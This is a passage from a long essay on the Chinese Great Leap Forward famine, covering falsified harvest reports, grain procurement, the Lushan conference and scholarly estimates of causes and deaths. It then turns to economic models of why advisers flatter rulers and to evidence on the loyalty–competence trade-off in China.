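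Mao and his colleagues doubted some of the reports they read. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, who was in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. The actual harvest was about 200 million tonnes, so even Tan's worst case was nearly double the real figure.

The government had few other ways to find out. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and the newspapers were printing claims of record harvests, known as "sputniks". But some accurate figures existed. Xue Muqiao, who directed the National Bureau of Statistics, advised his provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders and to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them later.

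### Quotas on grain that did not exist

Suppose a commune harvests 100 tonnes of grain, reports 150 and owes the state 30 percent. The state takes 45 tonnes, based on the reported harvest, and leaves 55. An honest report would have left 70. If the commune puts aside 10 tonnes for seed, its members have 45 tonnes to eat instead of 60. The next year the harvest falls to 85 tonnes, but the officials are afraid to admit it and report 150 again. The state takes another 45 tonnes. After seed, only 30 tonnes remain to eat, half of what an honest report would have left in the first year.

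At a 30 percent quota, officials who reported three and a third times the true harvest would owe the entire crop. Shandong's officials exaggerated by more than that, so the state cannot have collected the full quota on the reported figures, but it did collect much more than before. Liu and Wen, in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years*, put procurement at 24.6 percent of the real harvest in 1957, 29.4 percent in 1958 and 39.7 percent in 1959. Output fell by 15 percent in 1959. For every 100 tonnes farmers grew in 1958, they kept about 71. In 1959 they grew 85 and kept about 51, a drop of 27 percent, although the state later sold some grain back to the villages.

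The government had handled bad harvests better before. When floods hit Hubei in 1954, it cut the grain the province had to deliver from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent in 450,000 tonnes. Fan and colleagues find that provinces whose harvests fell had to deliver less in most years between 1954 and 1962, but not in 1959 and 1960.

When officials could not collect the grain they had reported, many accused the farmers of hiding it. Villagers hunted, beat and tortured neighbours they suspected, according to the Association for Asian Studies history. Like Lysenko when he talked of sabotage, these officials took evidence of failure as evidence of a crime, since an empty granary suggested that the farmers had hidden their grain well. Some farmers really were hiding grain or eating the crop before it ripened, and Bramall notes that fewer people died where they managed it. China's Communists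 had a precedent for such harshness in Stalin's countryside, where the officials' "first commandment", Bernstein writes in *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, was to fill the grain quota whatever the conditions.

### The Lushan conference

By the spring of 1959 Mao knew that parts of the Great Leap had gone wrong. He had told officials to return property the communes had seized from villagers, and on 17 April he forwarded to provincial leaders a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces had nothing to eat. When such reports reached Beijing that year, the central government told the provinces to find a solution, and within months they answered that the problem was under control. Party leaders met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi. A participant recalls in *Time*'s *No Dissent* that he expected the Central Committee to moderate its policies.

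Peng Dehuai sent Mao his letter on 14 July. Peng was a soldier, not an economist, but he had toured Hunan the previous winter and come to doubt the harvest figures. He began by praising the achievements of 1958 and called himself a simple man without tact. He then wrote that the small furnaces had wasted materials and labour, and that a "habit of exaggeration" had led officials to report miracles. He blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" for making the party try to reach communism too quickly, and said that political enthusiasm could not replace economic principles, but he did not mention famine. He advised against investigating who was personally responsible and suggested that most leaders, including himself, had failed to appreciate Mao's instructions.

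Mao answered on 23 July. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), he accepted the main responsibility for the steel drive and admitted, "I am a complete outsider when it comes to economic construction." He invited his listeners to contradict him. But he warned that his critics were only thirty kilometres from the rightists, and said he had always counter-attacked people who attacked him. He also said that if the army would not follow him, he would find another one.

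In the speech, Mao warned against publicizing every mistake. China had about 700,000 production brigades, the units that made up the communes, and he said that if each made one mistake and the newspapers printed them all, people would lose heart and the state would collapse. He also dismissed an Academy of Sciences team's investigation of communal kitchens in Changli county, which had found no merit in them. He complained that the team had attacked one point and ignored everything else. But he was willing to compromise on the kitchens, and said he would be content if a third of them survived.

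On 2 August, at a full meeting of the Central Committee, Mao called the high production targets a Buddhist idol that the party had set up to worship and now had to break. In the same speech he said that people who asked for freedom to speak wanted the freedom to break down the party's general line. The Committee followed him on both points. It cut the official figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, which was still too high, and it condemned Peng, who had complained of the exaggeration, and his supporters as an "anti-Party clique". In September Mao circulated a letter in which Peng thanked his colleagues for their patience and confessed to a bourgeois outlook.

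Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, explained the case against Peng to seven thousand officials in January 1962. *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone 1990) translates a passage of the speech that the party later left out of Liu's published works. He said that much of Peng's letter was factually correct and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. Peng's offence, according to Liu, was leading a faction with foreign connections, and people outside the faction who had made the same criticisms had been within their rights. Mao interrupted to agree.

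Peng had met Khrushchev on a recent tour abroad, and Khrushchev publicly criticized communes four days after the letter, so Mao may really have suspected a plot. Schoenhals and Stone find too little evidence to support the charge. Sugita (杉田) finds nothing in Peng's itinerary to support it either, in a study of the accusation titled *1962年の彭徳懐への外国内通批判に関して* (2012). He suggests that the leadership formally added the accusation in 1962 because it was adopting policies close to those in the letter and wanted to avoid blame for having rejected them. But Mao had already raised the matter in September 1959, when he told the party's Military Affairs Committee that some comrades had never been Marxists and warned against working with a foreign country.

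Local officials could not know that their facts might be acceptable from somebody else. The party criticized or labelled more than three million members and officials in the campaign against "right opportunism" that followed. Zhang Kaifan, a provincial leader in Anhui, had closed the communal kitchens in one starving county in mid-July, while the leaders were meeting at Lushan. He lost his post, and the kitchens reopened. Officials elsewhere kept reporting large harvests. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving and hid the deaths from their superiors.

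Yet Mao still accepted some criticism after Lushan. Three months after the Central Committee condemned Peng, the Academy of Sciences sent Mao its report on sparrows, and by March he had called off the killing. The Academy questioned only one measure, not the communes, the grain quotas or Mao's judgment, whereas Peng had criticized how the party made decisions. That difference probably mattered, but one success is weak evidence, because historians cannot count the warnings that scientists decided not to send. If advisers can safely raise only small questions, a ruler may correct minor errors while continuing with his most serious one. Ending the sparrow campaign did little for the hungry, since the state was taking a record share of the grain that same winter.

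### How much did Mao know?

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew from what they did with grain. Beijing decided how much grain to move between provinces, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to the villages. Using data from 1954 to 1966, the researchers compared these decisions with the severity of the famine in each province. From 1959 or earlier, provincial officials sold more grain back where hunger was worse. Beijing's transfers did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The researchers concluded that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government did not.

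China's foreign trade seems to support them. In 1959 the country exported 4.16 million tonnes more grain than it imported, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s, and it exported a large amount again in 1960. The exports from those two years would have given 34 million people a ration of 200 kilograms each. The government also held large reserves, which Liu and Wen put at about 20 million tonnes in April 1960, when the famine was near its worst.

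But a government that knew about the famine and put cities and exports first would have moved its grain the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's base of support, that famines had brought down Chinese dynasties, and that Mao eventually reversed his policies. These are good reasons to doubt that he wanted millions to die, but they don't show that he was unaware of the danger. The report he forwarded in April 1959 shows that he knew of serious hunger. He probably did not know its scale in 1960, partly because he had punished the people who might have told him.

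Mao learned about Xinyang on 24 October 1960. He sent colleagues to the provinces to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his home province of Hunan in 1961. The government then reduced procurement, sent millions of workers back to the land and imported 5.81 million tonnes of grain that year. By Fan and colleagues' estimates, deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961. If relief could work that quickly, earlier relief would have saved a very large number of people.

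### Why the harvest fell

Justin Yifu Lin (1990) blamed the fall in farm productivity on farmers losing the right to leave their collectives. If ten families share their harvest equally, a family whose extra day's work produces 10 kilograms of grain gets only one of them, so it is tempted to rest and let the others work. The threat that the hardest workers will take their land and leave gives the rest a reason to work. That threat disappeared when membership became compulsory in 1958. Lin compared national farm output with the land, labour and other inputs that went into it, and found that productivity dropped sharply in 1959 and stayed low until families began farming for themselves again around 1980.

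His theory explains the low productivity of the next twenty years better than it explains the famine. As Liu and Wen point out, farmers did not regain the right to leave the communes until the early 1980s, but the famine ended in 1961. It is also doubtful that many families could really have left their cooperatives in 1957, when the party treated withdrawal as opposition.

An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, assembled data for each province from published statistics, local archives and interviews with agricultural experts. They used them to estimate how the harvest changed with labour, land, fertilizer, weather and other factors. They included the food left in the villages, because people who have eaten too little all winter cannot plough or plant as well in spring. A heavy levy in one year therefore reduces the next year's harvest. These are the shares of the fall in output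 that they attribute to each cause:

- **Excessive procurement:** 51.7 percent, through its effect on farmers' strength
- **Labour and other resources moved out of farming:** 28.6 percent
- **Communal kitchens:** 17.5 percent
- **Bad weather:** 16.2 percent
- **More fertilizer and other modern inputs:** minus 15.8 percent, because these raised output

The removal of farmers' right to leave, the cause that Lin had proposed, had only a minor effect.

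The exact percentages are not very reliable. Procurement and the diversion of resources together explain just over 80 percent of the fall in the working paper, but 61 percent in the version that Li and Yang published in 2005 as *The Great Leap Forward*. The working paper also omits close planting, deep ploughing and insects from its list of causes. If the most zealous provinces planted most densely and also handed over the most grain, the estimated effect of procurement would include some of the damage done by close planting.

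The Chinese government preferred to blame the weather. In October 1960 the *People's Daily* announced the greatest natural disaster since the founding of the People's Republic, and the official verdict in Mao's time was that nature had caused seven-tenths of the famine. Weather station records partly support this explanation, since they confirm that conditions were poor in 1960 and 1961. The economist Shujie Yao treats bad weather and a reduction in the area planted with grain as the main causes.

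Most of the evidence suggests that weather played a smaller role. Liu and Wen note that natural disasters affected 13.7 million hectares in 1959, less than the 15.2 million in 1956 or the 20 million in 1963, when there was no famine. Kueh attributes barely 20 percent of the fall in output in 1960 and 1961 to weather, close to the 16.2 percent that An and colleagues estimated with a different method. Bad weather also can't explain the deaths at the end of 1958, because that year's harvest was good.

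### Why people starved when there was grain

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) argue that China grew enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. They calculated that, after procurement, the countryside kept on average almost three times as much grain as its people needed to avoid a high death rate, allowing for age and sex. They also found that during the famine more people died in regions that grew more food per head, whereas in normal times fewer people die in such regions.

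Rigid grain quotas, which the state set in advance from past harvests, could explain why farmers who grew more food had less to eat. Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain, and the state wants to leave everyone with 220. A productive region normally grows 400 kilograms per person, so its quota is 180. A poorer region grows 260, so its quota is 40. Then every harvest falls by 15 percent, but the quotas stay the same. The productive region grows 340 kilograms per person and keeps 160, while the poorer region grows 221 and keeps 181. Both regions go hungry, the productive one more so, even though the average harvest of about 280 kilograms per person would have fed everybody.

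Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this mechanism accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the famine's deaths. They emphasize that any central planner would have difficulty collecting new information and acting on it. Fan and colleagues object that quotas had responded to bad harvests in 1954 and 1956, so they attribute the rigidity of 1959 to false reports. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because quotas that adjusted slowly would have caused hunger even with honest officials, and false reports removed the government's main reason to change the quotas.

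Bramall gives the smaller harvest more weight in Sichuan than Meng, Qian and Yared do in their account of the famine. Rural people there had about 197 kilograms of processed grain each in 1957 and 133 in 1959. If the state had taken the same share in 1959 as in 1957, they would still have had only 155 kilograms, well below the 200 that he considers enough to live on. Lower output therefore accounts for 42 of the 64 kilograms they lost, and heavier procurement for the rest. His conclusion differs partly because he sets the minimum higher. People can survive for a while on much less grain than they need to stay healthy and work, so distribution looks decisive if the minimum is what would have kept most of them alive, while the smaller harvest looks decisive if it is what they needed to live normally.

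Liu and Wen think communal kitchens mattered most. In Sichuan, the death rate doubled in 1958 although the grain left in the villages had risen from 212 to 236 kilograms per person. The national famine ended in the second half of 1961, even though rural people had only 154 kilograms each that year. They argue that the kitchens explain both facts. At first people ate as much as they liked, and the food ran out early. Later, families who depended on the kitchens had no stores or private plots to fall back on, and the famine ended when the kitchens closed. Liu, Wen and Wei (2014), in *Communal dining system and the puzzle of the Great Leap Famine*, reach the same conclusion from data on 25 provinces.

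The kitchens clearly did harm, but Liu and Wen may exaggerate their importance. Officials inflated harvest figures more in 1958 than in any other year, so the apparent rise in grain per person may be partly an error that later revisions did not remove. The kitchens also closed at about the same time as the government imported grain, cut procurement and returned private plots, so their separate effect is hard to measure. Bramall adds that rationing had replaced free meals before most of the starvation began. If Liu and Wen are right, though, Mao's dismissal of the Academy's team at Lushan was a more harmful rejection of evidence than the order to kill sparrows.

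### How many people died

Demographers estimate the famine's death toll by subtracting the number of people who would have died anyway from total deaths. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate from 11 to 14 per thousand lowers the estimate by about two million deaths a year. Demographers also have to correct the records. Many babies died without ever being recorded, and some families hid a body to keep collecting the dead person's ration. But officials could also exaggerate deaths to get a lower grain quota. Estimates also cover different years.

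Liu and Wen think the most reliable estimates are those based on the censuses and a large 1982 fertility survey. These range from 17 million deaths (Jiang Zhenghua and Li Nan) to 30 million (Basil Ashton and colleagues), with Li Chengrui's 22 million and Ansley Coale's 27 million in between. Later historians give higher figures. Cao Shuji estimates 32.5 million, Yang Jisheng 36 million and Frank Dikötter more than 45 million. Bramall is sceptical of Dikötter's number. He says it repeats a claim by Chen Yizi, who had worked for an official team tasked with discrediting Mao's government. Bramall doesn't expect anyone to settle the question. Even the number of people who would have died without the famine is partly a guess, because more babies would have been born and some of them would have died.

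### How much was due to bad technique?

The sparrow campaign is the only unsound farming method whose national effect anyone has estimated. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the fall in crop yields to it, and between 6 and 7 percent of the deaths. Close planting and deep ploughing must have added to the losses, but nobody knows by how much. The sparrow campaign's share cannot be added to the percentages in An and colleagues' list, which already total 98 percent without it, because the two studies use different data and partly count the same losses.

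The state's extraction of grain caused more of the deaths than bad farming techniques did. If Meng, Qian and Yared are right, rigid quotas alone account for at least a third of the deaths, and that excludes the effect on later harvests of farmers being weakened by hunger. Nobody can cleanly divide the remaining deaths between the two causes, because each made the other worse. Bad techniques cut the harvest, the state took its quota anyway, and weakened people planted less the following spring.

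The backyard furnaces are hard to classify. They were an unsound way to make steel, but they also took workers from the harvest, which An and colleagues count as a diversion of resources. Chen Yun and Zhou Enlai had warned against growth on this scale before Mao silenced them. If economic planners count as experts, Mao caused far more of the disaster by overruling them than by overruling biologists.

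Most of the people who starved were still alive when Peng wrote his letter. Fan and colleagues put deaths at under a million in 1958, about 4 million in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. The crops sown in the spring of 1959 were already in the ground during the Lushan conference, so better agronomy could have done little for them. But the state had not yet collected that autumn's grain. Mao could have prevented many of the deaths of 1960 by lowering quotas, ending exports and releasing reserves, none of which required him to understand agronomy.

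## Why advisers tell rulers what they want to hear

After Peng Dehuai's fall at Lushan, Chinese officials had an obvious reason to fear punishment for reporting bad news. Economists and political scientists have also found reasons why advisers might mislead a ruler who has no wish to punish anyone, and why a frightened ruler might deliberately choose advisers who know less.

### The dictator's dilemma

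People who fear a ruler are afraid to criticize him, so he can't tell how many of them really support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this problem the dictator's dilemma in a 1998 book, and Wintrobe (2001) treats the resulting insecurity as the starting point for understanding dictatorship. In December 1989, for example, four days before his death, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had gathered in Bucharest and was visibly shocked when people jeered.

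*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the idea mathematically. Suppose crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and a ruler thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he is popular. If people are only slightly afraid, they cheer an unpopular ruler 10 percent of the time, so a ruler who hears cheering can be 87 percent sure that he is popular. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 90 percent of the time, the cheering raises his confidence only from 40 to 43 percent.

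In their model, the dilemma begins when people are so afraid that their cheering no longer convinces the ruler's opponents that he is popular. He can then call out security forces that he may not need, or do nothing and risk losing power. Partly free elections make the choice easier because they give him and his opponents a better idea of how much support he has.

Wintrobe was writing about political support, but his reasoning also applies to technical reports. If nine out of ten farm managers whose vernalized fields had failed still reported success on Lysenko's questionnaires, a favourable answer was weak evidence that the crop had succeeded, just as a terrified crowd's cheering is weak evidence that it supports its ruler.

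### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who cheer for a ruler in public while hiding their doubts. He calls this behaviour preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a definition of the term as expressing a preference in public that differs from the one a person holds in private. Kuran extends Wintrobe's idea about misinformed rulers by adding that people who hide their doubts also mislead one another, and each may wrongly think he is almost alone in having them.

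A government can silence a whole profession by punishing one person, because some experts speak only after others have. Suppose ten engineers all doubt the design of a dam. One will speak whatever the others do, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the government silences the first engineer beforehand, nobody speaks, and a minister counting objections would find none, although the other nine still doubt the design.

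### Yes-men

The economist Canice Prendergast showed that advisers may flatter even a boss who has no power to frighten them. Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers firms that have to rely on a manager's opinion of how well an employee has worked. In the version of the argument given by Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to know a number and asks an employee to investigate. The boss can't check the answer, but he has a rough estimate of his own. An employee who has worked hard will usually get closer to the truth, and therefore to the boss's estimate, than one who has guessed. So the boss rewards answers close to his own. An employee who works out what the boss thinks can then earn more by moving her answer towards it.

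Suppose a minister thinks that a new way of sowing will raise yields by 20 percent. His agronomist finds a gain of 4 percent but reports 15. If the minister gives both figures equal weight, he will settle on 17.5 percent, whereas an honest report would have brought him down to 12. He will also be more confident, because an expert seems to have confirmed his view. If five departments all shift their figures towards his in this way, he will think he has five independent confirmations, even though their reports mostly repeat his own opinion.

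Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in Prendergast's theory should hide his opinion until his staff have reported, while real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. One explanation it offers is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who may think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. This fits China's provincial leaders in 1958 well. It can't explain why Mao, who had no superior to impress, openly favoured deep ploughing months before the party ordered it everywhere.

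There are ways to prevent this kind of flattery. The boss can wait for the harvest and reward whoever predicted it best. Prendergast finds that firms may do better not to tie pay to performance, since an employee on a fixed salary gains nothing by agreeing with the boss, though she also has less reason to work hard. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) argues that a well-designed contract can secure both hard work and honesty. But the employee has to trust the boss to keep to the contract. A court can make a company do so, but nobody can force an unchecked ruler to keep a promise not to punish bad news, as Chinese scientists learned in the Anti-Rightist Campaign.

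### Why a ruler might choose a weaker adviser

In the explanations so far, the ruler wants good advice but doesn't get it. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains why he might choose less competent advisers. It uses a version of the loyalty–competence trade-off, the idea that able advisers are more dangerous to a ruler, so threatened rulers prefer less able ones.

In their model, a rival challenges the ruler. With probability *q* the ruler is vulnerable, which means he will lose power unless he adopts a safe policy that lowers his payoff by *C*. A risky policy avoids that reduction and does no harm if he isn't vulnerable. He can't tell whether he is vulnerable, so he hires an adviser who judges this correctly with probability *θ*. He can choose an adviser of any accuracy, from no better than a coin toss to always right. But he doesn't know how large a reward, *R*,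 the rival would give the adviser for betraying him.

An adviser who sees no danger tells the ruler so, because she gains nothing from a false alarm. If she sees danger and reports it, the ruler adopts the safe policy, survives and pays her a wage, *w*. If she sees danger but tells him that he is safe, he adopts the risky policy. If he really is vulnerable, he then falls and the rival pays her *R*. But if she misjudged the danger, he survives, discovers that she lied and imposes a punishment, *π*.

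Her decision depends on how sure she is. When she sees danger, the probability that the ruler really is vulnerable is

*a* = *qθ* / [*qθ* + (1−*q*)(1−*θ*)].

If she lies, she can expect *aR* − (1−*a*)*π* on average. If she is honest, she gets *w*. Comparing the two shows that she stays loyal as long as

*R* ≤ *w* + [(1−*q*)(1−*θ*)/(*qθ*)](*w* + *π*).

The expression in square brackets is the odds that she is wrong about the danger. These odds fall as she becomes more accurate, so a smaller reward is enough to tempt her. An adviser who is never wrong could betray the ruler without fear of punishment, and would do so for any reward larger than her wage.

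### A worked example

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 30 percent of the time (*q* = 0.3), the wage is 1, the punishment is 49 and the safe policy costs 1. The reward for betrayal varies between advisers and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10, so small rewards are common and very large ones are rare. The ruler can hire an adviser who is right either 80 or 90 percent of the time.

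| | 80 percent accurate | 90 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a danger she sees is real | 63% | 79% |
| Largest reward she would refuse | 30.2 | 14.0 |
| Chance that she hides a danger she sees | 5% | 25% |
| Ruler falls because of an honest mistake | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Ruler falls because of betrayal | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Total risk of overthrow | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| Ruler adopts the safe policy | 36.1% | 25.6% |

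The more capable adviser makes half as many honest mistakes that are fatal to the ruler, but she betrays him so much more often that his total risk is higher. Her advantage is that he has to accept the drawbacks of the safe policy less often.

The ruler prefers the abler adviser if the gap between the value of keeping power and the value of losing it is below about 4.2, and the weaker adviser if it is above that. At a gap of 4, his average loss is 0.643 with the abler adviser (9.7 percent of 4, plus 25.6 percent of 1) and 0.648 with the weaker one. At a gap of 8, his average loss is 1.03 with the abler adviser and 0.94 with the weaker one.

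The effect in this example is fairly small, though. If the ruler could choose any level of accuracy, he would pick about 90 percent with a gap of 2, 86 percent with a gap of 4 and 84 percent with a gap of 8. He would never go much below 82 percent, because a worse adviser would miss so many real dangers that his risk would start to rise again. If the gap were larger than about 9, he would do best to ignore advisers and always adopt the safe policy. Other numbers would give other results, but even a very frightened ruler would not want a very inaccurate adviser.

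### How repression raises the stakes

Egorov and Sonin then ask what makes the gap large. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution removes an experienced rival and may leave the winner unchallenged for a time. But it gives him a reputation for killing his opponents, so whoever overthrows him later will probably kill him too. Because he has more to lose, he hires weaker advisers. He also keeps executing rivals, since he has no good reputation left to protect.

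The model always has an outcome in which every winner kills the loser, simply because everyone expects it. Under some conditions it also has one in which rivals spare one another and rulers can risk having able advisers. As evidence that this happens, Egorov and Sonin mention that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held office more than once.

The Soviet Union provides a rough test of whether rulers who have less to lose if they are ousted listen to better advisers. Stalin had his main rivals killed. Khrushchev made Vyacheslav Molotov ambassador to Mongolia after Molotov tried to remove him in 1957, and Khrushchev received a pension when he was ousted in 1964. He therefore seems to have had less to lose than Stalin, so we would expect him to have listened to better advisers. Researchers in most sciences did gain more freedom under him, but he kept Lysenko in farming, the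 subject that mattered most to him.

### From losing power to losing a harvest

Egorov and Sonin list the Great Leap Forward among the disasters that their theory helps to explain. This is hard to justify, because in their model a ruler picks the weaker adviser to make himself safer. In the example above, the weaker adviser lowers his risk of overthrow from 9.7 to 7.2 percent. She makes more mistakes in total (about 20 percent of the time, compared with 15), but the additional ones are all false alarms, in which the ruler adopts a safe policy he didn't need, and the Great Leap Forward was not a result of too much caution.

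To explain such disasters, the authors also argue that an adviser whom the ruler chose for her poor judgment will give poor advice even when his survival isn't at stake and she has no reason to betray him. They attribute their own examples, including the Russian invasion of Ukraine, to inner circles that failed to warn the ruler, not to treason. If advisers are as accurate about farming as they are about plots, the weaker adviser in the example will be wrong about wheat 20 percent of the time and the abler one 10 percent. Doubling the error rate on every ordinary decision could do a country enormous harm.

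But a ruler doesn't have to use the same people for both jobs. He can employ a dull but loyal chief of police and a brilliant agronomist, because an agronomist commands no troops and has little to offer a rival. Stalin had no reason to think Nikolai Vavilov could overthrow him. The theory works better for ministers, generals and provincial leaders, who have power of their own. Choosing ministers for loyalty may still affect technical decisions indirectly, since ministers often decide which experts the ruler hears. Someone like Lysenko will find it easy to impress ministers who can't judge an experiment themselves.

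The model also leaves out the behaviour that did most harm in China. In the model, loyal advisers always tell the truth and the ruler punishes only lies. But Mao punished Peng for a letter that even Liu Shaoqi considered largely correct. The officials who kept quiet after Lushan were not trying to bring Mao down, and an official did not have to be incompetent to stay silent. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov describes the people around Vladimir Putin as yes-men, but Prendergast's theory explains yes-men better than Egorov's own.

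### Insecure rulers and unchecked rulers

In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers choose worse advisers because they fear losing power, whether or not anyone can block their decisions. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that mistakes also get through more easily when a regime has fewer controls on its leader, but they treat this as a separate, complementary explanation.

A ruler who is less often vulnerable should therefore choose better advisers. Suppose the ruler in the example is vulnerable only 10 percent of the time. The abler adviser knows that any danger she sees may well be a false alarm, so she hardly ever risks a lie. His chance of losing power is 1.1 percent with her and 2 percent with the weaker adviser, and he also adopts the safe policy less often with her. He should prefer her however much he has to lose.

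Some of the evidence fits this. Francisco Franco brought able economists into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, after sharply reducing repression. Egorov told Kellogg Insight that regular changes of leader used to have a similar effect in China, where each new president in effect restarted the process. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a model in progress in which the ruler's ability also matters, because a capable ruler can employ a capable deputy and expect to win any contest between them. Gehlbach's example is Kemal Atatürk, who relied on İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years as president of Turkey. Idi Amin of Uganda, who had no regular deputy, is the opposite case.

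Unchecked power and insecurity often go together. If nobody can overrule a leader, his opponents can stop him only by removing him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. A leader above the law also has more to enjoy in office and is less safe after leaving it, because he has weakened the courts that might have protected him. A prime minister who loses an election, by contrast, can usually retire safely. So removing the checks on a ruler may well make him more afraid. But a few rulers have been both unchecked and fairly safe, and for them the theory predicts good advice.

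Fear of losing power does not easily explain Mao's mistakes in 1958. His colleagues had held back his economic plans in 1956, but by early 1958 he had beaten them. If that fear had been the main cause of his mistakes, he should have made the worst ones earlier, when he was weaker.

### Why a secure ruler may still get bad advice

A secure ruler may care less about being right. In the model, he wants an able adviser because he suffers from his own mistakes, but when a farming policy fails, the villagers suffer most of the harm. Suppose a mistake does 100 units of harm to the country and 1 to the ruler, and a better adviser would reduce the chance of making it by 10 percentage points. She is worth 10 units to the country but only 0.1 to him. If she argues with him or expects some of the credit, he may decide she isn't worth the trouble. An elected leader doesn't suffer all the harm from his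 mistakes either, but voters can increase his share by removing him. The famine weakened Mao, but he remained chairman of the party until he died in 1976.

A ruler may also be overconfident. People who seize power have usually ignored someone who told them to be careful. Suppose a hundred rebels each have a 5 percent chance of winning, and their advisers tell them so. About five will win, and each will remember that his advisers expected him to fail, even though they were right about the odds. Mao's party won the civil war in 1949 after losing most of its army in the 1930s. That plausibly made it easier for him to believe that willpower could overcome material limits, though historians can't measure this, and he did admit at Lushan that he was ignorant of economics.

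A ruler's security in office doesn't discourage flattery and may encourage it. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, offers another explanation of why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent people, based on subordinates' other career options. An able official may expect the next ruler to employ her, so she has less reason to be devoted to the present one. If the ruler looks certain to stay for thirty years, she loses that option. She is then less likely to betray him, but her whole career depends on his good opinion. She will promptly report a plot against him, but may still tell him that a failing wheat crop is healthy.

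An unchecked ruler can therefore get bad advice whether he is afraid or not. If he is afraid, he may appoint people who can't see a problem, and better appointments would help. A secure ruler can safely appoint people who do see it, but they may decide not to mention it. Better appointments wouldn't fix that, which calls for independent tests and a credible promise not to punish bad news.

### Tests of the trade-off

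Most of the evidence on whether rulers give up competence for loyalty comes from China, where researchers can study the careers of thousands of officials. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that decides on promotions. They measured each leader's performance by his province's economic growth.

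Provincial leaders connected to top politicians won promotion more often, but only if their provinces grew quickly. One standard deviation of extra growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for others, a large difference given the average promotion rate of 7 percent. The researchers think top politicians could safely promote able people they already trusted. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, and so less likely to compete with him, which supports this reading.

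They also considered whether patrons knew more about conditions in provinces run by former colleagues. That advantage should have faded as a leader's record in office grew longer, but it didn't. Growth is an imperfect measure of ability, however, because it also depends on luck and on figures that provincial officials help produce.

So the trade-off is real, but a ruler can escape it by finding people who are both able and loyal. He may also worry about it only when filling senior posts. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, argue that the party can reward good economic results in junior officials, who threaten nobody, and be more careful about senior ones. Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, found a similar pattern among civilian politicians between 1927 and 2014. Strong ties to the army helped them join the Central Committee but hurt their chances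 of reaching the Standing Committee, particularly if they didn't belong to the leader's network.

*How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022; journal version 2024) uses more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army since Mao's death to test whether danger makes leaders value loyalty more. Around the political crises of 1987–1989 and 2012, the share of generals on the Central Committee with career ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 percent. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 percent.

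Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results using the same data. But when they changed how they classified years as periods of domestic threat, the results changed substantially, and some reversed direction. The findings on foreign threats held up better, though their size varied. Mattingly has published a reply. With so few crises to study, the evidence that domestic threats make Chinese leaders favour loyalty is weak, though the evidence that foreign threats make them favour experience is better.

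McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a capable army may also be fairly safe for a ruler during a foreign crisis, because officers who overthrow the government then have to defeat the enemy themselves. The stronger the enemy, the less attractive a coup becomes, so a ruler who badly needs able officers may have less to fear from them.

*Mao's last revolution* (Bai and Zhou, 2019) provides the most direct evidence about Mao, using the careers of Central Committee members between 1945 and 1982. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Mao purged competent members, and mediocre ones took their places. Capable young members were especially likely to lose their positions, possibly because they could hope to work for his successor and so put less effort into being loyal to him.

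This seems to support the trade-off strongly, but it doesn't show that Mao acted out of fear. The researchers' earlier conference paper, *'Mao's Last Revolution'*, suggested that he had more at stake once the new regime was established, so able colleagues looked more like challengers than helpers. The published article says that competent subordinates had become less valuable to him because the regime was now secure. That is nearly the opposite of what Egorov and Sonin's theory implies about a ruler with little to fear.

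The purges also came too late to explain the Great Leap Forward. In 1958 Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun still held senior posts and knew as much about the economy as they had two years earlier, but Mao had silenced them.

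## When Stalin and Mao deferred to scientists

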